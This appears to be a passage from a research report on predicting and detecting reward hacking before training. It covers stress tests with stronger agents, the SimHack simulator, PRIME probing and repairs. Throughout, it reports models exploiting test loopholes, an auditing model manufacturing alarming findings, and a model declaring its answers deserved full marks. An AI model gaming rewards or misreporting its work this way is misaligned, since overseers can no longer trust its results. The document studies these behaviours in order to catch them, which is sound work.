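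A very steep S-shaped curve looks the same as a step, so the most useful result is the curve's width, which is how many times larger a network must be for the share to rise from 10% to 90%. If the share goes from almost none to almost all between two neighbouring sizes, the designers know only that the width is less than a factor of 1.5.

Twenty runs per size would give a rough answer. If the true share is 50%, the standard error is about 11 percentage points, compared with 6 for 80 runs. An exploit that appears in 5% of runs would not appear in any of the 20 about 36% of the time, so the experiment would be better at measuring the width of the change than at finding the smallest network that can hack.

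The designers should also check whether the individual results at each size form two groups. Zhao and colleagues used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the results depart from the closest distribution with a single peak. Two groups whose shares change gradually would mean that the behaviour changes in kind but without a sharp threshold, while a single group that shifts downwards would mean that it changes by degrees.

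Another check is whether several continuous measures change at the same point. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) does this for a model during training, with measures such as word length and vocabulary. For the merging car, designers could record how long it stands still, how often the motorway cars brake and how long journeys take. If all three changed suddenly at the same network size, the way any one of them is scored would be unlikely to explain it.

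Doing a few hundred training runs is practical for a small traffic controller but not for a large language model. Zhao and colleagues used less computation by resetting only the final layers of a finished model and training it further, repeating this 80 times for each mixture of training data. Scores on a multiple-choice exam split into two groups for the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, but not for the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Developers could similarly repeat the reinforcement-learning stage from a single starting model, but this would miss any variation that comes from training the starting model itself.

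## How well a stronger run forecasts the planned one

If a stronger agent exploits a reward, designers infer that the planned policy may exploit it too, and if the stronger agent behaves well, that the planned policy probably will as well. Either inference can be wrong, and how much designers can trust a test result depends on how often each is wrong.

### False alarms and misses

A false alarm occurs when the stronger agent finds an exploit that the planned policy would never reach. In the merging task, for example, the larger networks stopped the joining car and the smaller ones let it merge. A designer who tested a large network but planned to use a small one would have repaired the reward for no immediate benefit.

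A miss occurs when the stronger agent behaves well but the planned policy exploits the reward. The stronger agent may have settled on a different behaviour, like the cleaning robot with enough charge for the whole house. It may also be so good at the task that it gains little from cheating, or it may never have found the exploit during its run.

The numbers in this table are invented. Suppose designers test 100 rewards, 30 of which the planned policy would exploit. The test flags 27 of those 30, but also 35 of the other 70.

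| Test result | Planned policy would exploit the reward | Planned policy would not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 27 | 35 | 62 |
| Clean | 3 | 35 | 38 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Before the test, each reward had a 30% chance of being exploited in the planned run. A flag raises that chance to 44%, because flags are right in 27 of 62 cases. A clean result lowers it to 8%, because clean results are right in 35 of 38 cases.

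The table is about what the planned policy will do, so it doesn't contradict the earlier point that good behaviour is weak evidence that no exploit exists. A flag proves that an exploit exists, but the planned policy may not use it. If an exploit exists but neither the stronger run nor the planned policy finds it, the reward counts as safe here.

How much the test can be trusted depends on the share of rewards that are exploitable. These figures assume that, whatever the share, the test flags 90% of the exploitable rewards and half of the others.

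| Exploitable rewards out of 100 | A flag is right | A clean result is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 98% |
| 30 | 44% | 92% |
| 60 | 73% | 77% |

If a careful team's rewards are mostly sound, most of the alarms it sees will therefore be false. A high miss rate does more damage than false alarms. If the test flagged only 18 of the 30 exploitable rewards, a clean result would be right 74% of the time, hardly better than the 70% designers would get by assuming every reward was safe.

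A test with many false alarms can still be worth running. Suppose each flag leads to a day of repairs and each exploit that reaches the planned run wastes ten days. Without the test, 30 exploits waste 300 days. With it, designers spend 62 days on repairs and lose 30 more to the three exploits they missed, so they save about two days per reward, not counting the stronger runs.

That calculation assumes that every repair works. A flag counts as correct if the planned policy exploits the reward in any way, even if the stronger agent used a different exploit. If the two agents use the same exploit for only 18 of the 27 correctly flagged rewards, and designers repair only the exploits they saw, 12 of the original 30 rewards remain exploitable instead of 3. The saving then falls to about 1.2 days per reward.

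Designers can identify some false alarms by starting an agent of the planned strength from a policy that already performs the exploit and training it further. If the agent stops using the exploit, the flag was probably a false alarm. If it keeps using the exploit, the planned policy could benefit from it but may not find it.

### What it would take to measure these errors

Pan and colleagues do not report how often a flag or a clean result is right. They built a flaw into all nine of their proxies and compared networks of many sizes without treating one as the planned policy. Deng and colleagues, who created SimHack, measure a different kind of error, the error in their predictions of when hacking starts.

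To measure the rates in the table, researchers would need a large set of rewards, both sound and flawed, written for ordinary projects. For each reward, they would train both the planned agent and a stronger one several times, then compare the results. They would also have to decide what counts as exploitable, because chance affects training. A reward that the planned agent exploits in one run out of five doesn't clearly belong in either column.

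Such a study would be large but possible. In Deng and colleagues' dataset, a training run took about 13 GPU-hours for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and about 49 for one with 4 billion. If the smaller model were the planned one, five runs of each model on each of 100 rewards would take about 31,000 GPU-hours, roughly three and a half times what the whole dataset took. Even then, the estimates would be rough. If the test flagged 27 of 30 exploitable rewards, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 74% to 97%.

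### Predicting onset from smaller runs

SimHack, which Deng and colleagues released in October 2026, predicts when a planned run will start to hack. It learns from runs of a weak model and forecasts a stronger one, the reverse of a stress test. Its main test used 992 medium or hard programming problems. A model could earn full reward by solving a problem or by exploiting a loophole in how the environment checked the answer.

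Instead of a language model, the simulator uses only the probabilities that an attempt at each problem will be correct, a hack or something else. To get the starting probabilities, developers sample many answers to each problem from the planned model before any reinforcement learning and record how often each kind occurs. On one problem, for example, 20% of the answers might be correct, 2% hacks and 78% neither.

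The simulator then follows the planned recipe, which sets the problems at each training step and the number of attempts the model makes at each problem. It draws the outcome of each attempt at random from the current probabilities. With 16 attempts at the example problem, the chance of at least one hack is 28%.

Next it updates the probabilities, making an outcome more likely if it earned more reward than the other attempts at the same problem. It adjusts the odds of each outcome relative to the "something else" category, so the three probabilities still add up to 100%. If it multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.35 and those of a hack by 1.65, the example problem goes from 20% correct and 2% hacks to about 25% correct and 3% hacks. The outcomes also change the probabilities for other problems, since a model that learns to cheat on one problem may start cheating on others.

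The simulator repeats these draws and updates until the end of the planned run and records the onset, again with a threshold of 50%. Because the draws are random, the onset varies between simulations, so Deng and colleagues ran 100 simulations per recipe to get a distribution.

Deng and colleagues set the strength of each update in the simulator using reference runs, which are real training runs of a smaller model. They fitted the simulator so that its predicted probabilities matched the behaviour recorded at every step of those runs as closely as possible. From ten runs of a 0.6B model, all with the same recipe, they predicted the onset for a 4B model under eight recipes that differed in learning rate, problem order and number of attempts per problem.

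They then trained the 4B model ten times on each recipe to check the predictions. SimHack's predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. The predicted and real rankings of the recipes, from earliest onset to latest, had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match.

For comparison, they repeatedly split the ten real runs of each recipe into two groups of five and used one group to predict the other. This gave an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. The simulator was more accurate than these real runs, even though it was fitted to a much smaller model, because five runs are too few to pin down a typical onset, while 100 simulations average out most of the random variation. With enough real runs, direct measurement would be more accurate, because real runs contain no modelling error.

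A forecast from five runs of a recipe missed the median onset in five more runs of the same recipe by 23.5%, so a stress test that uses a single run of a stronger agent cannot precisely predict when the planned policy will start exploiting the reward.

SimHack's advantage was smaller for early onsets. Designers who want to stop training before hacking takes over need to know about runs where it starts unusually early, so Deng and colleagues also predicted the step by which a fifth of runs would have reached the threshold. They scored these predictions with a loss that penalises forecasts more for being too late than too early. SimHack's average loss was only slightly lower than that of the real runs (0.079 versus 0.083).

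One of the eight recipes also makes both methods look more accurate than they are, because its error was exactly zero for each. This recipe had a lower learning rate than the others, and its runs probably never reached a 50% hack rate. When a run never reaches that rate, Deng and colleagues record the last step of training as the onset, so any prediction of "never" would have zero error. Without this recipe, the average errors would be 12.9% for SimHack and 26.9% for the real runs.

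### What the simulator costs and what it can't predict

The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, less than three target runs of the 4B model at about 49 GPU-hours each. Actually running all eight recipes five times each would take nearly 2,000 GPU-hours. Once fitted, the simulator can simulate further recipes on an ordinary processor with almost no extra compute.

The 133 GPU-hours do not include measuring the planned model's starting behaviour. Deng and colleagues sampled 1,024 answers to each of the 992 problems, about a million in all and roughly twenty times as many as an average 4B training run produced. Sampling takes less compute than training, and designers could manage with fewer answers, but this step could well use more compute than the reference runs.

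The SimHack simulator combines the rates of hacking before training with the training recipe, including the number of rollouts and the order in which problems appear. Counting hacks before training can't replace the simulator, because a higher starting rate doesn't reliably mean an earlier onset.

To choose a safer order, Deng and colleagues simulated many orderings of the same problems, picked four that they had designed by hand to delay hacking, and trained a model on each. On average, hacking began 96.6% later than with four standard orderings, and the share of problems that the model solved honestly before then was 4.7% higher in relative terms. Hacking began earlier with an easy-to-hard ordering than with many of the others. Deng and colleagues suggest that hard problems are concentrated late in such a run, when few correct answers compete with the hacks.

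Training problems are commonly ordered from easy to hard. Reward exploits could start later in a stress test that shuffles the problems than in a planned run that begins with the easy ones.

SimHack's accuracy depends on how similar the reference and target runs are. Both used the same problems and the same loophole, and the small model also learned to hack. The results show that SimHack can predict when a familiar exploit will take over, but not whether a larger model will find one that the smaller model never used.

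The simulator is also less reliable for exploits that the planned model has not yet attempted. If none of 1,024 sampled answers to a problem is a hack, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. SimHack replaces a measured rate of zero with a small positive number, because otherwise it could not calculate the odds. The forecast for that problem then depends partly on the number chosen.

A designer could try to combine the two methods by fitting the simulator to runs of the stronger agent and starting it from the planned policy's probabilities. The stronger agent's runs would show how quickly the exploit spreads once it appears, while its initial rarity would be measured from the planned policy's answers. The main evaluation went only from a smaller model to a larger one, so the designer would need to test this use separately.

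### Asking a model about exploits during training

Another approach is to look for changes in the model before its behaviour changes. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, published in June 2026, defines PRIME as a model's ability to judge whether a solution is correct, predict whether the proxy will accept it, and explain how a wrong solution could pass. The researchers trained a 14B coding model on programming problems using an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes. A more complete set of tests supplied the true reward.

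At regular points in training, the researchers showed the model a fixed collection of wrong solutions that passed the proxy's tests. For each solution, they asked whether it solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and why. The model saw no test results. Two other language models graded its replies from 0 to 5, and the PRIME score was the share of solutions for which all three replies received at least 4. Because the solutions stayed the same, changes in the score had to come from changes in the model.

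The score passed 0.35 at about step 124. The hack rate reached 25% and stayed there from about step 164, so the score gave roughly 40 steps of warning. The model consistently learned to judge correctness first, then to predict whether the tests would pass, and finally to explain the exploit.

The hack rate rises during training, so any score that also rises could precede hacking without adding information beyond the current hack rate. To check for this, the researchers compared checkpoints with similar hack rates but different scores, using 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began. The table gives the average hack rate 20 steps later.

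| Current hack rate | Low PRIME score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 5% | 18% | 37% |
| 5% to 15% | 12% | 31% | 56% |
| 15% to 30% | 25% | 48% | 63% |

The score adds information beyond the current hacking rate. A model that rarely hacked but had a high score went on to hack more than a model that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time but had a low score. This pattern holds in every row, but checkpoints from the same run resemble one another, so the evidence is weaker than 200 separate observations would be.

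Asking the model direct questions also worked better than reading its reasoning. In about a third of the cases where the model could explain an exploit when asked, the exploit did not appear in what it wrote while solving problems.

The warning depends on a fixed collection of exploits, but designers usually lack examples before training. They could collect some from a stress-test run with a stronger agent, then question the planned policy about them during its own training. If the planned policy can't explain why the exploits work, hacking is probably further off, at least by those routes.

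A high score does not always mean that hacking is about to start, because the score measures whether a model can recognise an exploit, and a model can do that without any incentive to use it. When the researchers switched a hacking model to the true reward, its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, but its score stayed near 0.73. Stronger models may also recognise exploits before training begins, in which case a threshold of 0.35 would trigger a warning at step 0. The researchers chose that threshold to describe their own runs, and they tested the method only on coding tasks with known loopholes.

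### Measuring why a behaviour spreads

SimHack learns the effects of training from data without explaining them. Two papers from late 2026 try to measure the causes more directly.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait in a population. Here the population is a model's possible answers, and a trait is any feature of an answer, such as praising itself or exploiting a loophole. In its simplest form, the equation is

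change in average trait = Cov(w, s),

where s is the trait level of an answer, w is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with more of the trait tend to gain probability.

Suppose that 10% of answers contain a trait and a training step multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.2 on average. The share rises by 2 percentage points, to 12%. If only 0.1% of answers contain the trait, the same factor raises the share by 0.02 points. If no answer contains it, the share stays at zero, however large the reward would be.

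The researchers simulated a trait that tended to accompany good answers, and made the reward depend on answer quality. The trait spread when it accompanied good answers and declined when it accompanied poor ones, and the equation tracked these changes closely. A trait that never appeared could neither spread nor decline, which helps explain why weak agents can be poor guides. If a weak agent never produces an exploit, its run provides no measurement of how fast the exploit would spread, even if the reward for it is enormous. A stronger agent that produces the exploit provides that measurement, but the exploit could spread at a different speed in the planned policy, where it may be rarer or compete with different alternatives.

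*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework is meant to identify and measure the training pressures that make a trait more common, so that researchers can test explanations they have mostly argued about in words. Apollo and its collaborators checked it on several reinforcement-learning set-ups.

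Knowing why an exploit spreads could help designers interpret a stress-test run. If it spreads because honest solutions are scarce, a weaker planned policy faces the same pressure, probably more strongly. If it spreads because the stronger agent can carry it out reliably, the planned policy may be safe for longer. But to make a forecast, designers would still need to know how often the planned policy shows this behavior at the start of training.

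### When there is no trend to extend

Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating trends is not enough to make machine-learning systems safe, because phase transitions came with little warning. SimHack might seem to contradict this, since it extrapolates from a small model to a larger one with good accuracy.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different situations. The small model in SimHack's reference runs already used the exploit, so there was a trend to extend. The smaller traffic networks merged normally, so records of their merging could not have shown that a larger network would stop the car instead. Likewise, OpenAI's best-of-n curves could predict a decline in gold reward only after there was enough data to show the curve bending.

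A stress-test run partly avoids the problem by replacing extrapolation with interpolation. If designers test one agent weaker than the planned policy and one stronger, a single threshold between them would show up as a difference in their behaviour. But the designers still wouldn't know which side of the threshold the planned policy falls on. Worse, a behaviour could appear and disappear between the two tested strengths, as it does for the cleaning robot, which fails only when it has enough charge for two rooms.

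Pan and colleagues recommended combining trend extrapolation with methods that detect new behaviours inside a network before they dominate. The PRIME study offers some early evidence for this. Its researchers looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that corresponded to the three abilities. The patterns appeared at about steps 22, 43 and 96, only a few steps before the corresponding answers to direct questions, so they gave little extra warning. When the researchers removed the patterns, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding problems fell only from 61% to 59%, so the patterns play some part in hacking.

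### Choosing what to strengthen, and by how much

Designers should first decide how the planned policy might become stronger. A controller that will later receive better sensors should be tested with more precise observations. If the planned run may last longer than scheduled, the test run should also be longer. The proxy reward and any AI judge behind it should stay as planned.

Raising the settings in separate runs is better than raising them all at once. An agent that is stronger in every way may be the most likely to find some exploit, but it may settle on one that requires its finer actions and miss another that longer training alone would have exposed. Separate runs also show which change led to an exploit. Longer training is a good first test because it costs the least. Any money left could pay for one run with every setting raised.

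The published results do not give a single factor by which to strengthen the agent. A roughly fivefold increase in size made little difference in OpenAI's experiment but greatly raised the hack rate in the PRIME study. It makes sense to increase the size in steps, for example to 3, 10 and 30 times the planned size, and watch the proxy reward. If the reward is still rising at the last step, a larger agent might find something new. If it has levelled off, further increases are less likely to help, though the reward can also level off because the agent has stalled.

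Increasing the agents' size in steps also helps designers judge how much an exploit matters. An exploit that appears at 3 times the planned size deserves more concern than one that appears only at 30 times, because the planned policy is more likely to reach it through a lucky run or a modest upgrade. Designers also need several agents at the planned size to tell whether the stronger agents behave differently because they are stronger.

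The compute needed for a run can grow more slowly than model size. In Deng and colleagues' dataset, the 4B model had almost seven times as many parameters as the 0.6B model, but its average run took less than four times as many GPU-hours, partly because it was about a fifth shorter.

### How many runs

A single run can easily miss an exploit that a repeat would find. The table gives the chance that at least one run finds an exploit, assuming each run finds it independently with the same probability.

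| Chance per run | 1 run | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% |

For the same compute, several runs of a moderately stronger agent may be more likely to find an exploit than one run of a much stronger agent. Suppose the moderately stronger agent finds an exploit in 30% of runs and uses 50 GPU-hours per run, while the much stronger agent finds it in 50% of runs and uses 200. Four runs of the moderately stronger agent also use 200 GPU-hours, and they have a 76% chance of finding the exploit at least once.

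Training runs that differ only in their random seeds can produce models with different habits. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a 2B model 60 times with different seeds and let it choose its own reward for each answer. Zhong used two versions of the question that asked for the reward, with 30 runs for each. Within each version, only the seed varied, and every run used the same prompts in the same order. Some models claimed human-like feelings, some produced strings of hyphenated words, and one said in its answers that they deserved full marks. Zhong calls the experiment mostly a toy project. Letting a model reward itself probably magnifies chance differences, so runs on a fixed proxy reward may vary less.

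An average can hide the one run that found an exploit, as with the Riverraid agents that halted the plane, so designers should also check each run separately.

### Retuning for each agent

A larger network often needs a different learning rate. If designers reuse the planned policy's settings, the larger network may train badly and never get far enough to find an exploit, which would produce a false negative. Deng and colleagues' results suggest that this could easily happen. Their runs with a little under half the learning rate of the others apparently never reached a 50% hack rate, although the model and the loophole were the same.

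Designers should tune the stronger agent by comparing settings on proxy reward, because that is what the planned training will maximise. Choosing settings by true reward would tend to select against hacking and make the test less sensitive. Designers should also try roughly the same number of settings for each agent. If they tried ten for the larger network and only one for the planned network, a difference between the two could come from either size or tuning.

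### Measuring the true reward independently

The measure of true reward must not share the proxy's flaws. If one AI judge supplies the proxy reward and a similar judge measures the true reward, an answer that fools the first may also fool the second, in which case the test will not reveal the exploit. People who judge the results should not know which agent produced them, since they may look harder for faults in the work of an agent they suspect of exploiting the reward.

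It helps to measure something that the reward leaves out. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They measured the quality of its investigations and also the realism of its conversations, which they did not directly reward. The realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0 during training, slightly above a larger model's score. If the model had only learned to get high scores from the judge, there would be no particular reason for its conversations to become more realistic.

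Designers should also decide in advance how large a fall in true reward counts as a flag. If they choose the threshold after seeing the results, they can set it high enough to dismiss an unwelcome one. Suppose true reward has a standard deviation of 10 across rollouts, and designers judge 32 rollouts from each of two agents. The difference between the averages then has a standard error of 2.5, so a fall of less than 5 could easily be chance. A lower threshold would catch more exploits but raise more false alarms.

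### Testing again after a repair

A reward needs to be tested again after it is repaired. The PRIME researchers showed this by closing two of the three loopholes for a model that was already hacking. After 60 more steps of training, the model was using the remaining loophole in 49% to 61% of its attempts, depending on which one they had left open. The hack rate had levelled off at about 65% in the original run, with all three open, so closing two of them prevented very little hacking.

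Rosu and Wang first rewarded their auditing model for how worrying its findings were, then for identifying a behaviour they had planted in the model under investigation. The auditing model exploited both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or by describing conclusions it had not established. Rosu and Wang then based the reward on a judge's comparison of two investigations of the same model. This reward was harder to exploit, but they also had to include models with nothing to find to keep false accusations rare.

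After a repair, designers can continue training from the policy that found the exploit, restart from the original model, or do both. Continuing is usually quicker. When the PRIME researchers trained a hacking model on the true reward for 80 steps and then restored the flawed reward, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A policy that has hacked before is therefore a demanding test of whether a repair has closed a loophole. But it may keep trying variations on its old exploit, so a fresh run is more likely to reveal a different one. Because the hacking policy could return to hacking, designers should not start the planned run from it, even after training has made it behave well.

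Repeated testing has diminishing returns. In the invented example, 12 rewards were still exploitable after one round of repairs, and a second test that also detected 90% of exploitable rewards would flag about 11 of them. But the stronger agent may reliably do honest work under the three rewards that the first test missed, in which case the second test would probably miss them again. Designers are more likely to catch such cases by judging a sample of the planned policy's own work throughout its training.
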